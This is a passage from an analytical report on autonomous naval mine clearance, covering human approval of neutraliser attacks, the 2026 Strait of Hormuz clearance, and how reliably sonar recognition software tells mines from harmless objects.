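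Finally, a navy could require approval for every object in peacetime and allow unattended attacks only in combat. A person would decide when the combat period began and ended, and during it the software would make every judgement about individual objects. This follows the logic of breaching on land, but the boundary between peace and combat can be hard to draw. The June 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran, for example, was followed by new fighting within weeks. Crews would also use the unattended mode for the first time in war, after practising a different procedure. One remedy is to run the software in the background in peacetime, recording what it would have attacked while operators make the real decisions. A commander would then have some evidence about its mistakes before relying on it.

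Of these designs, the surveyed box seems the most defensible for a first attempt, because it limits the harm a wrong judgement can do and doesn't depend on an operator answering in time. It would be of little use in an unsurveyed strait, where a navy is usually in the greatest hurry.

### The HII and Thales demonstration

On 3 November 2026 Thales and HII, America's largest military shipbuilder, announced a demonstration of "end-to-end" autonomous mine countermeasures. The press release, published in Seapower as *HII and Thales Successfully Demonstrate Expeditionary PathMaster's Autonomous End-to-End MCM* (2026), divides the work into "find", "fix" and "finish".

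HII's REMUS 620 underwater vehicle searched on its own, using a Thales sonar that views a contact from several angles. Thales software with automatic target recognition then helped operators classify and locate the mine-like objects. In the last stage, the companies used ANGLER, a remotely operated vehicle from a Thales subsidiary, to find the objects again and identify the mine by sight. A portable operations centre connected the equipment.

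So people took part in at least the middle of the chain, since the release mentions operators in connection with classification. It uses "autonomously" to describe the search, and the vehicle it describes for the final stage is of a type that a person normally steers. For that stage, the release omits who looked at the picture, who gave permission to attack and whether anything exploded. Its statement that ANGLER provided "the means to engage and neutralize the identified mine" would fit a demonstration that stopped before the charge fired.

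"End-to-end" therefore seems to mean that equipment from several suppliers carried one job from detection to neutralisation. This is useful because a contact's position can pass from one vehicle to the next without anybody retyping it. It does not show that the chain could run safely without approval, but it might make the approval easier to remove later. Once the search vehicle and the neutraliser share software, removing the pause between them may need little new engineering.

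Both companies have customers for this equipment. Cazalet's *Thales moves forward with development of uncrewed systems for MCM role* (2026) reports that the U.S. Navy has given Thales a contract for remote minehunting. Britain has ordered REMUS 620 vehicles for the Royal Navy, which will operate them alongside support ships, according to Naval Today's *UK orders US underwater drones for mine-hunting ops* (2026). The vehicles are expected to "locate and clear" mines, according to the same article, but in the demonstration the REMUS 620 only searched.

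### Whether any navy has fielded unattended neutralisation

No navy appears to have publicly fielded a neutraliser that attacks without a person's approval. By 2016 the American and British militaries had tested fully autonomous mine disposal, according to Shephard's *UDT 2016* (2016), though much of that programme was secret. An official said that removing the operator would require a change in naval doctrine, and that a human would keep the final decision until all sides were happy to leave it to the machine. Barracuda's later tests without a tether have not changed the U.S. Navy's plan to keep an operator.

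Mine clearance in the Strait of Hormuz relied partly on an old method, although the strait would have been an obvious place to use an unattended weapon. The International Maritime Organization estimated in June 2026 that the shipping lanes held about 80 mines, and Iran could attack whoever came to clear them. Citing the Financial Times, Stephen N R describes four months of work, mostly at night, in which uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed. Small teams of divers could then go out in inflatable boats and fix charges to the suspected mines. Robotic craft could also destroy mines, but the article does not cover who approved their attacks.

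In April, former officers and specialists described the American process to Reuters in general terms, in a report that Deccan Herald published. Vehicles send their data to crews outside the minefield, who identify the object and then choose how to neutralise it. One available neutraliser, Archerfish, sends video to its operators through a cable.

In the same article, Mark Bock, a retired U.S. Navy captain who works for Thales, discussed groups of uncrewed systems that would search for, identify and destroy mines in one process. "That doesn't exist today," Bock said, adding that every nation is trying to achieve it. This is indirect evidence, because Bock was talking about joining the steps, not about who approves the attack. Secret programmes may also be further along.

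A sailor on a ship miles from a minefield can still approve every shot, so official statements about progress can easily give the wrong impression. AFCEA reported that Captain David Chase, a retired officer on the U.S. Navy's expeditionary warfare staff, said in February 2026 that the navy was "removing the man from the minefield". Chase was describing where sailors work. The uncrewed influence sweep is the closest thing to unattended clearance that is publicly known to be in service.

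## The view that specialists on the scene must confirm

An operator on a ship miles from the mine who approves a shot from a picture is a human in the loop. Under a stricter view, machines would do the searching, but trained mine-warfare crews and divers near the object would decide what it is and dispose of it. If a vehicle found a steel cylinder in a shipping lane, for example, a small boat would bring the specialists, who could examine it for as long as they needed before they blew it up, lifted it or left it alone.

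A disposal team counts as on the scene without entering the water if it steers a tethered vehicle from a boat above the suspected mine and watches live video. The team has to know mines and be able to take another look at the object.

Vianello and Giorguli, a retired admiral and a retired master chief petty officer of the Italian Navy, make the strategic case for keeping such people. In *Why Modern Navies Still Need a Mine Countermeasures Force* (September 2026), they argued that mines work through uncertainty as much as through explosive. Even old mines oblige a navy to clear the water and verify the result before ships return, and shipowners and insurers then have to believe it. They therefore think navies need a credible mine countermeasures force however much they invest in autonomous systems. In June, in The Maritime Executive's *Hormuz and the Era of Assymetry*, they had also called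 for a "balanced, gradual evolution" towards those systems.

The argument for having a specialist confirm every object is that verification depends on knowing what the navy destroyed. A shipowner learns little from a report of 40 destroyed mine-like objects, because all 40 could have been pipes. If specialists report eleven mines of two types at known positions, planners can compare that with what the enemy had and how it lays mines. They may then notice a gap in a row where another mine should be.

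### What a specialist can find out at the object

The type of mine determines which signals might set it off and where the explosive sits, so it affects how a team approaches the mine and where they put the charge. American officials said in March 2026 that Iran was using two of its own designs, according to CBS News' *U.S. intel assessment says military identified at least 10 mines*. The Maham 3 is a moored mine with magnetic and acoustic sensors and a reach of about 10 feet (3 metres). The Maham 7 rests on the seabed and targets medium-sized ships, landing craft and small submarines. Sonar can usually tell a moored mine from a bottom mine. Telling bottom mines apart may depend on a fitting on the far side of the case or under silt, where a single photograph would not show it.

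Anti-handling devices, which fire the mine when somebody moves or opens it, are a weaker reason to go close. A diver can look for unusual fittings or wires, but can't see a device inside the case, and touching the mine to find out may set it off. The safe course is to assume the device is there and destroy the mine where it lies. A specialist who knows which types of mine carry such devices can help just as well from a ship.

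If an object is buried, a camera may show only a rusty curve in the sand. A diver can feel for the edges or clear some of the sand by hand, but this is dangerous beside a mine that responds to magnetism and sound. Machines are getting better at finding mines, though somebody still has to identify what they find. The U.S. Navy's Knifefish underwater vehicle can find both buried and exposed mines, according to Forecast International's *Strait of Hormuz Under Threat of Mines* (2026).

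A well-made dummy mine has the right outline and may deceive both a sonar operator and someone looking at a still image. A diver at arm's length may recognize it by a missing sensor cover or the seam of an oil drum. Identifying the dummy saves an explosive charge and, more usefully, lets the commander know that the enemy is bluffing in that area. If the diver is still unsure, destroying the object is usually safer than examining it further.

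People are most clearly needed when a commander wants a mine intact, because an expendable neutraliser can only destroy it. Someone has to judge whether the mine is safe to move, attach lifting gear and take it somewhere analysts can read its settings. Those settings might reveal a ship counter or show which sweep would work on the rest of the field. Specialists told Defense News that navies sometimes use divers to gather intelligence (*How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz*).

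The Italian minehunter *Rimini* is built for this division of labour. Naval Mine Warfare's *Hybrid Mine Countermeasures* describes a ship that can work in or near a minefield and carries autonomous underwater vehicles, remotely operated vehicles and divers. One crew can take an object from first detection to disposal, without handing the task to people who have never seen the sonar record.

### The European trials of 2025

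Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations*, reported from two exercises off Sesimbra, Portugal, where navies tested more than 200 uncrewed systems over three weeks in September 2025. The French Navy's part came close to what this view recommends. An A9-M underwater vehicle surveyed the seabed, analysts on shore studied the sonar data, and divers or remotely operated vehicles confirmed the possible mines. A French diving officer said people still did most of the classification, after taking the data off the vehicle. The officer wanted AI on board the vehicle to do it instead.

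People also had to deal with equipment failures and accidents. A British REMUS 100 overheated several times, so its crew cooled it with blankets and launched it earlier in the day. Two German uncrewed boats collided. A fishing boat strayed into the area and damaged the French vehicle so badly that officials withdrew it. None of these failures involved misidentifying an object, so they are a reason to keep technicians nearby but offer little evidence about who should identify mines. Commander Andreas Montag of the German Navy said that adding robots had made command more complicated and required more people.

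One exercise result supports using machines instead of divers to confirm finds. Up to six German Quadroin underwater vehicles worked together, some sweeping the seabed while others went straight to each find and filmed it. Rui Madeira, who commands the Portuguese Navy's divers, said that this was the first time they had detected mines, identified them and obtained video of each in a single mission. If the video is good enough, an expert can identify an ordinary mine without a dive. But an exercise can't show how well this would work if an enemy had buried or disguised the mines.

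### How the United States cleared the Strait of Hormuz

The clearance of the Strait of Hormuz is the main recent case of specialists working alongside uncrewed craft in a war. Public information about it comes mostly from U.S. Central Command, unnamed American officials, and a *Financial Times* report of 6 September 2026 that other outlets retold.

It is uncertain when the minelaying began. *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) puts the start in early April, but officials had told CBS News of about a dozen mines in March. According to CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships* (2026), the Pentagon assigned MQ-9 Reaper drones to support the mine search that month, and satellite image analysts helped.

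Two destroyers, neither of them a minehunter, passed through the strait on 11 April. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) described their passage as "setting conditions" for clearance, and Fortune (2026) reported that underwater drones would follow within days. The navy first spent several weeks clearing a southern route near Oman, and by early May it was directing merchant ships there.

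The usual lanes in the middle took longer. Admiral Caudle told Congress on 12 May that full-scale clearance "can only be done in an uncontested environment" (Fabey, *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*). Britain and France had prepared a multinational mission to follow a peace agreement, but new attacks on ships in July set it back (gCaptain, *Hormuz Strikes Threaten Progress on Europe's De-mining Mission*, 2026).

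The Americans continued their night work for four months while the two sides exchanged fire. Newsit's *Financial Times*, a Greek retelling of the *Financial Times* report, identifies one of the robotic boats as the Common Uncrewed Surface Vessel, which can tow a sonar. Israel Hayom's *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026) says some of the divers' inflatable boats may have launched from the USS *Miguel Keith*, a large floating base. The three mine countermeasures ships that the navy normally keeps in the Gulf had been in other oceans since at least early June.

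It is harder to establish who destroyed the mines. The best-known description of a diver swimming up to a mine and attaching a charge comes from Bill Hamblet, a retired navy captain who had served in the Gulf. World Israel News' *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes him explaining what "usually" follows a sonar search, but some retellings turn this into an account of the mission itself. Hamblet also said that robotic craft could carry the explosive, and Bryan Clark named SeaFox and Archerfish as suitable types, but neither man said that the navy had used them there.

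Officials also give different accounts of who cleared the mines. Admiral Cooper of Central Command credited "navy divers, navy SEALs, and US air power", according to Binnie's *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes*. But Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that the military had hired private companies to remove or detonate the mines. Divers certainly took part, but no public account gives separate detonation counts for divers, contractors and robotic craft. Some mines may also have been recovered intact, but nobody has said publicly whether the navy kept any for study.

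Cooper's announcement on 28 August covered only the strait's recognised shipping lanes, and he gave no total. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which the U.S. Navy directs, was still warning of "drifting or uncharted mines" on 25 August, the day of President Trump's announcement (Hromadske's *US Navy carried out secret four-month mine-clearing operation in Strait of Hormuz* (2026)). The warning covered the area near the traffic separation scheme, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO*. Shipowners trusted the southern route more than the rest of the strait.

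### Eighty mines or eleven

The published numbers are hard to reconcile, partly because they count different things.

| When in 2026 | Whose figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | US intelligence | At least 12 | Mines in the strait |
| May | US intelligence | At least 10 | Mines that US forces had identified |
| June | International Maritime Organization (IMO) | About 80 | Mines in the usual shipping lanes |
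| Late August | US officials | More than 100 | Suspected mines that underwater vehicles had located |
| Late August | US officials | More than 200, including 11 real mines | Mine-like objects cleared from the main lane |
| Late August | People familiar with allied assessments | 80 to 150 | Mines that Iran had laid |

*IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026) reported the IMO's figure of 80 mines on 26 June. The figure is an estimate, and it may not be independent, because a week earlier the tanker owners' association Intertanko had given 80 as the latest number it had, according to *Normal shipping through Hormuz unlikely until mines cleared* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). Stephen N R mentions only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Wittels and colleagues date a Pakistani report of a mine near Oman to mid-June, and this may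 be the same sighting or a second one.

The count of 11 comes from officials cited in Axios's *That sucker is open* (2026), who said Iran had properly deployed only a few of them. If 80 mines lay in the lanes in June, about 70 are unaccounted for. Some may have drifted away, and the count excludes any that the navy removed from the southern route. Iran may also have laid far fewer than people feared. The most worrying explanation is that mines remain, as American allies privately suspected, according to Hindustan Times' *US says Iranian mines cleared from Strait of Hormuz*. An American source in the same article dismissed the figures of 80 to 150 as outdated.

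If the officials' numbers are right, about one mine-like object in 18 was a mine. How strongly this supports close inspection depends on when someone identified the 11 real mines. If specialists identified the objects before anyone detonated them, they could have avoided nearly 190 needless explosions. If teams blew up every mine-like object and then drew conclusions from the blasts and debris, the specialists confirmed little in advance. The public accounts fit either procedure.

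It is also not public who approved each detonation. A team leader in an inflatable boat may have had the authority to fire, or may have had to radio a commander for permission every time. The contractors may have needed a naval officer's approval. If robotic craft destroyed any objects, their operators may have seen live video, a still image or only sonar. The Hormuz clearance therefore shows that a navy relied on specialists near the mines, but not that it required them to confirm each one.

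Their presence also did not settle whether the lanes were safe. In late October, just after the Revolutionary Guards had demanded proof, Cooper repeated that the routes were clear (Republic World's *Strait of Hormuz Cleared of Iranian Sea Mines, Commercial Ships Sail Freely*). Iran then reported that mines had hit three tankers on 1 December (IBTimes UK's *Iran Reports More Tanker Blasts Near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026) and another in the eastern part of the strait on 2 December (Al-Monitor's *Iran says tanker catches fire after hitting sea mine*, 2026), but these reports are unconfirmed. Maritime agencies have often attributed damage in the area to unknown projectiles (The Straits Times' *Iran says three tankers hit naval mines near the Strait of Hormuz*). Iran and the United States have opposing interests in whether shipowners believe in the mines, with Iran benefiting if they do. Vianello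 and Giorguli are right that shipping needs assurance, but a diver's findings can't provide it unless the navy publishes them. Central Command has not released a list of the mines or their positions.

### Danger, numbers and pace

An obvious objection to this view is that it puts people back beside the explosive. No American casualties were reported at Hormuz, but the teams worked in the dark within reach of Iranian missiles, drones and boats. Clark told the *Financial Times* that their boats and helicopters also lack defences. Some specialists would rather stay away from the mine. Lieutenant Commander James Carpenter, who commands a Royal Navy diving squadron, said a fundamental principle of bomb disposal is "to use remote means whenever possible" (Schuler, 2026, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*).

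There are also few such specialists. Mine warfare gets less than 1 per cent of the U.S. Navy's budget, an analyst told Michigan Public (2026). Britain's support ship for a possible Hormuz mission carried just over 100 specialists. For a training exercise off San Diego in June, an American disposal group planned to use three rigid-hull inflatable boats, some rubber raiding craft and two Kingfish underwater vehicles, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Looks to Fleet-wide Expeditionary Mine Warfare*. A unit of that size can handle a shipping lane, but not several straits and harbours at once.

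Pace is harder to judge. The operation dealt with some 200 objects in four months, fewer than two a day, but the search, the fighting and the secrecy all took time, so the divers may not have been what slowed it. Pentagon officials had told lawmakers in April to expect the clearance to take six months (PBS). Clark said the same month that wargames suggested uncrewed systems could clear the strait in weeks if nobody opposed them (Dee, 2026, *UDT 2026*). The real operation was opposed, so it doesn't refute that estimate.

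A navy can keep the specialists and reduce the danger by first sending a tethered vehicle with a camera. Suppose its pilot, a trained disposal diver in a boat at a safe distance, could dismiss nine out of ten harmless objects from live video. With 200 objects and 11 mines, that would leave about 30 for a closer look. Divers would then enter the water only for objects the pilot could not identify on video and for mines the commander wanted intact, and the team could destroy the other mines remotely. But no diver would check the 170 objects the pilot had dismissed, so a mine among them would stay in the lane.

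## How well software tells mines from other objects

Software that sorts sonar contacts can dismiss a mine and leave it in the lane, as a pilot watching video can, but on a much larger scale. It can also mistake a pipe for a mine and send a charge to it. How often it makes either mistake depends on the seabed, the mines and a setting that the navy chooses.

### From echo to score

Each pulse from a side-scan sonar returns a line of echoes, and a computer stacks the lines into a picture as the vehicle moves forward. A synthetic aperture sonar combines the echoes from many pulses, as if the vehicle carried a much longer sonar. According to McKay and colleagues, this method gives the sharpest sonar images available.

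ATR software usually works in two stages. In the first, a fast program called a prescreener searches the whole image and cuts out a small patch around anything unusual. *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (Moore, Hurt and Malof, 2026) used a prescreener that picks out strong reflections. A prescreener of this kind misses a mine that reflects too little sound, and the second stage cannot recover it.

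The second stage classifies each patch. Older programs compared the patch with simulated pictures of mines, or measured features that engineers had chosen, such as the shape of the shadow. Most recent research uses a neural network, a formula with up to hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network scores patches that people have labeled, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors.

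The trained network turns a patch *x* into a score *s* = *f*(*x*), typically between 0 and 1. The software flags the object as mine-like if *s* is above a threshold *t*. Somebody has to choose the threshold, because the network doesn't determine it.

### Missed mines and false alarms

Four measures describe how well this works:

- The probability of detection is the share of mines in the area that the sensor and software pick out as contacts.
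- The probability of classification is the share of those detected mines that the software labels mine-like.
- The probability of false alarm is the share of harmless objects that the software labels mine-like.
- Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are mines.

If software detects 90 per cent of mines and correctly classifies 80 per cent of the ones it detects, it flags only 72 per cent of the mines present. False alarms are harder to express as a percentage, because nobody can count every harmless object on the seabed. The Pentagon's test office therefore uses "false classification density", the number of objects wrongly called mine-like per unit of area searched (DOT&E).

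Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more mines. The figures below are invented, for an area with 20 mines and 1,000 harmless objects:

| Threshold | Mines flagged | Mines missed | Harmless objects flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 300 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 56% |

Each row shows the same software at a different setting. A company could truthfully advertise that the software finds 95 per cent of mines, or that most of the objects it flags are mines, but not both at the same setting. The best row for a navy depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

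Researchers often combine the two errors in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of mines flagged: F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A perfect classifier scores 1, or 100 per cent.

### The best results from 2026

Moore and colleagues ran the most demanding of the recent tests, using 500,000 patches of synthetic aperture sonar imagery from three regions with different water and seabed conditions. They trained each network on two regions and tested it on the third, whose seabed was not in the training data. The best network reached an F1 of about 92 per cent. Two smaller networks from earlier research, retrained in the same way, reached about 70 and 71 per cent.

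This large improvement came mostly from using bigger networks and training them more carefully. It also shows that good results on familiar data are a poor guide to performance elsewhere. All the main networks classified their training images almost perfectly, but their scores in a new region ranged from about 75 to 92.

The software would probably do worse at sea. The researchers picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test images, which a navy can't do before a mission. They also chose their training settings using results from the same test regions. Their test sets contained about one target for every four other patches. The validation set they used to check training had one for every 159, which is probably closer to a real seabed.

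Precision depends heavily on the proportion of targets. If precision and recall were both 92 per cent in the test, the network would have flagged about 1.9 per cent of the harmless patches. With 159 harmless patches for each target, the same error rates would produce about three false alarms for every target found, and precision would fall to about 24 per cent. A higher threshold would recover some of that precision, but the network would miss more targets.

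*Mine-JEPA* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used much less data, a public set of 1,170 side-scan images made with Portuguese Navy divers. When the network only had to separate mine-like contacts from everything else, it reached an F1 of 0.935 and found about 91 per cent of the mine-like contacts. When it also had to tell empty seabed from harmless objects, its F1 fell to 0.820, and it scored lowest on the harmless objects, at 0.734.

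The lower figures matter more for mine clearance, because a boiler is harder to reject than empty sand. The two-class test had only 86 patches, so a few different answers would have changed the score by several points. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other sonars or a wider range of mine types. They call the two-class task "mine vs. non-mine", although the labels in this set mark mine-like contacts, not confirmed mines.

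### Why complex seabeds are harder

A cylinder's sonar shadow can merge with those of nearby rocks, and sand ripples produce their own rows of highlights and shadows. *Terrain characterisation for online adaptability of automated sonar processing* (Guerneve, Loizou and colleagues, 2024) reports that SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for underwater vehicles, used automatic target recognition (ATR) in minehunting and found that its performance fell rapidly outside easy conditions. Strong seabed textures caused false detections and hid real objects, while marine growth and scouring by currents changed how objects looked. Detection also got worse at longer range, where shadows cover more of the seabed.

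One method measures how hard mines are to detect in each area while the mission is under way. The software inserts a simulated mine at random places in the sonar image the vehicle has just recorded, adjusts it to look like real sonar data, and runs the ATR program on the result. Because the position of each simulated mine is known, the software can calculate how often the program finds one at each spot. It repeats this many times to map the probability of detection, taking from half a second to a minute per image. The vehicle can then return to the weak areas at the end of its mission.

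The map is useful because it shows where a lack of contacts may not mean a lack of mines. Flat sand with no contacts is probably clear, but marine growth may hide a mine. However, the published demonstrations of the map used simulated missions, and its accuracy is limited by the quality of the fake mines. Guerneve and colleagues also found that the difficulty of an area of seabed depends on the viewing direction, so a vehicle needs two passes at right angles to measure it properly.

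Since then, the larger networks have become much better at handling unfamiliar regions. It is less clear whether they have solved the problem of rough ground, because Moore and colleagues give one overall figure for each network without separating flat seabeds from complex ones.

### Few mines to learn from

Developers have few images of real mines for training software, because mines are rare and navies seldom publish images of them. *SCTD 3.0* (2026) offers a large collection of sonar images from real marine surveys, but it covers common underwater targets in general.

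One remedy is to start with a network already trained on ordinary photographs. In the tests by Moore and colleagues, this improved every network they tried and raised one network's F1 score from 33 to 88 per cent. Starting with photographs also worked better than starting with radar or ultrasound images, even though those look more like sonar. The researchers suspect this is because the photograph collection is much larger and more varied.

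Synthetic sonar images also help, though less reliably. When Kwon and colleagues added about 256,000 synthetic patches to 153,000 real ones, their three-class score rose from 0.799 to 0.820. With another training method, the same addition lowered the score from 0.774 to 0.693. Kwon and colleagues also varied their training images in ways that suit colour photographs, and a network prepared this way did worse than one without such preparation.

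Software may still fail to recognise a mine of a type it has never seen. McKay and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that many classifiers have to give every object one of the labels they learned, even if it fits none of them. A new mine with an irregular case may therefore be labelled a rock, possibly with a high score. The researchers proposed checking whether an object fits any known category and reporting it as an anomaly if it doesn't. It would be sensible for a navy to have a person examine these anomalies, although they would also include harmless objects such as old refrigerators and lost anchors.

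A minelayer can drop decoys, such as oil drums that look just like mines on sonar. Software that flags a decoy has correctly classified it as mine-like, and more training on the same kind of sonar image can't help it tell such decoys from mines. Each decoy it flags also lowers the share of flagged objects that are mines.

An enemy might design an object to exploit a weakness in the software. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024), a review, lists a 2021 study of such an attack on a side-scan sonar classifier. To do this at sea, a minelayer would have to build the deception into the mine's shape or coating and know something about the navy's software.

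### Retraining in days: Project AMMO

Software that performs poorly in new waters can be retrained on images collected there, if the navy can do it quickly enough. Retraining used to take the U.S. Navy up to six months. Alex Campbell of DIU explained the problem by saying that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii (Latent AI, one of the contractors).

In the fall of 2022, DIU hired five companies for Project AMMO to build tools for monitoring, retraining and redeploying the recognition software on underwater vehicles (ExecutiveBiz). At an exercise a year later, the navy cut the time for an update from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Commander Eli Ford said that the new models had been trained against an "expanded threat environment" (Verdict). Domino Data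 Lab, one of the five companies, now says that retraining takes six days, down from 12 months, and that installing the new model on the vehicles takes another six.

Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported that new funding would extend the project beyond mine countermeasures.

All these figures measure speed, not how many more mines the retrained software found or how many fewer rocks it flagged. Retraining also requires correctly labelled images, so people or vehicles first have to go back and identify the objects. Suppose a navy identifies 50 contacts in its first week in a strait and finds that three are mines. The software could learn a lot about local rocks and rubbish from the 47 harmless objects, but it would learn little about the enemy's weapons from three mines. Quick retraining is therefore likely to reduce false alarms sooner than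 it reduces missed mines.

The navy also ends up with many versions of the software. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, a navy official named Haase expected to need a "fleet of models" and a register of which model suits each environment. A crew could then load the wrong model for the seabed, and test results for one version may not apply to a later one.

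### What the Pentagon's testers found

Laboratory scores don't measure the effects of the vehicle, the weather or the crew. The best public evidence on complete systems comes from DOT&E, which has followed the mine countermeasures package of the littoral combat ship, a small American warship, for more than a decade. The package includes a helicopter with a laser for finding mines near the surface, and the uncrewed boat with its towed sonar. Much of the detail is classified, and the most specific public findings are old.

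An earlier version of the sonar, the AQS-20A, produced too many false classifications in tests up to 2015. To reduce them, the navy searched the same area several times and deleted contacts that did not reappear. This reduced false classifications to an acceptable level in some conditions but made little difference in others, and the extra passes slowed the search. The sonar had also not been shown to meet its requirements against "stealthy" bottom mines in a single pass.

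The system also made bookkeeping errors, sometimes recording one mine as several contacts. The crew then made further attack runs on a mine it had already destroyed. Better recognition would not have fixed this, because all of those contacts corresponded to a real mine.

The navy has since replaced that sonar with the AQS-20C. DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)* recommended in 2023 that the navy find and correct the software failures that occurred in operational testing. The office reserved its findings on effectiveness for a classified report.

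The laser detector did well in very favourable conditions. In other conditions it missed too many mines, or produced so many false classifications that crews might have to wait for better conditions or search again (DOT&E). DOT&E also warned that if the detector finds a smaller share of mines than the navy's planning software assumes, the commander will underestimate how many remain. In a 2012 notice about classification software for the helicopter's mine detector, the navy wanted 95 per cent of mines classified as mines (SAM Daily (2012)).

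Tests can overstate how well software performs, and the Knifefish underwater vehicle is the clearest example. In 2019 navy operators ran 12 missions with it near the entrance to Boston harbour, in two areas with dummy mines. Machine-learning software analysed the data after each mission. DOT&E noted that the areas resembled those where the developers had tuned the software, and that the developers had already used the same types of dummy mine. The test gave no data on other mines, or on whether the system could tell mines from harmless objects that look like them. By fiscal 2024 the navy had dropped Knifefish from the ship's package (DOT&E).

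More recent testing has not filled these gaps. The navy ran no operational tests of the package in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E could not determine whether it was effective because it had too little data on the laser detector and the helicopter's neutraliser. The navy's programme office has told the testers it doesn't intend to do the performance evaluation they want. DOT&E's report came out on 13 March 2026, during the war with Iran (Military Times (2026)). A few weeks later Admiral Caudle defended the equipment as a very good package (Navy Times (2026)), which may be true but can't be confirmed from the public test record.

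### Ten mines among 200 contacts

The 2026 prize challenge, whose rules also required a person to approve each attack, had unusually explicit targets for detecting bottom mines. DIU preferred a probability of classification of at least 60 per cent and a probability of false alarm of at most 40 per cent. These contest thresholds do not show how well any system performed, and Ceder's report on the three winners gives no error rates.

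Suppose a vehicle just meets both figures in an area with 200 contacts, of which 10 are mines. This is close to the proportion that American officials gave for the main lane at Hormuz. Suppose also that the percentages apply to each object separately:

- Of the 10 mines, the software flags 60 per cent, which is 6, and misses 4.
- Of the 190 harmless objects, it flags 40 per cent, which is 76.
- It therefore flags 82 objects, and 6 ÷ 82, or about 7 per cent, are mines.

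A flagged object is still very probably harmless. Four of the 118 objects that the software didn't flag, or about 3 per cent, were mines, so a flag only roughly doubles the chance that an object is a mine.

Suppose a second look rejects 95 per cent of the remaining harmless objects, the figure DIU required of vehicles that attack bottom mines. About 4 of the 76 would remain. If the second look keeps all 6 mines, then 6 of the roughly 10 remaining objects are mines, or 61 per cent before rounding. The second look accounts for most of the increase in the share of objects that are mines, but it can't recover the four mines that the first look missed, because no vehicle goes back to them.

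This result assumes that the second look is independent, meaning that whatever fooled the first sensor doesn't also fool the second. Another sonar pass from the same side is unlikely to be independent, and a good decoy may fool any sonar. If the second look rejected only half of the 76, 14 per cent of the remaining objects would be mines. The result also assumes that no mine drops out, which is generous because DIU's preferred figure for the attacking vehicle's chance of finding its target again was only 60 per cent.

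The share of flagged objects that are mines also depends on how many mines are present. If one of the 200 contacts were a mine, that share would be less than 1 per cent after the first look.

DIU does not define its false-alarm figure, which could also mean that at most 40 per cent of flagged objects may be harmless. In that case, software that flags 6 mines at the first look could flag at most 4 other objects, compared with 76 under the other reading. A navy that buys equipment to such a specification needs to settle the definition first.

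### What a "probable mine" label can support

Navies define "probable mine" differently, so the label needs to come with the evidence behind it. On the figures in the example, it could support the following:

| Evidence behind the label | Share that are mines | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| One sonar pass | About 7% | Recording the position, routing ships around it and sending a vehicle back |
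| Two independent looks | About 61% | Putting the object near the top of the list for a camera or diver |
| A clear view from a camera or diver | Not in the example; depends on the view and on who or what judges it | Calling the object a mine, and if possible naming the type |

Even after two looks, about four in ten of these "probable mines" would be something else. A lane with no labels could still contain mines, since four mines in the example never received a label.

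A confidence score can be as misleading as a label, though it looks more precise. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 objects with a score of 0.9 are mines. Many networks' scores are not well calibrated. Moore and colleagues trained their network with a method that gives less weight to easy examples, and they warn that this leaves its scores poorly calibrated. Such a network can still rank mines mostly above rocks, even if the share of mines among objects it scores at 0.9 is far from 90 per cent.

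Calibration can also fail when the vehicle moves to new waters. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on a test set with seven mines for every 30 harmless objects. In a strait with one mine for every 159 harmless objects, only about 20 per cent of the objects it scores at 0.9 would be mines, even if mines and harmless objects looked just as they did in the test. A rule of engagement that let a neutraliser fire above 0.9 would mostly destroy harmless objects there.

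*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) describes two measures of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap, and maximum calibration error is the worst gap. The average can be misleading for mines because most contacts are harmless and get low scores, so it may look excellent while the few high scores are badly wrong. A rule that depends on high scores needs a check on those scores in particular.

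To be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the objects scored above a threshold are mines, a navy would have to identify 59 such objects and find that every one was a mine. That is more mines than a navy is likely to find. By the American count, the main lane at Hormuz yielded only 11 real mines. The navy would therefore have to lay realistic dummies among harmless objects on a similar seabed, and repeat the test each time it retrained the software.

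## Whether a person can check the machine well and in time

A navy that can't prove its software is reliable may depend on a person to catch mistakes. That person must recognize when the software is wrong, and their answer must reach the vehicle while it is still beside the object.

### Do people and software do better together?

Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people at Dalhousie University in Canada, none of them trained sonar operators. They looked at sonar images of the seabed and clicked on any mine they saw or on a box marked "no mine". Half the images contained a synthetic mine. In some rounds, an ATR system drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

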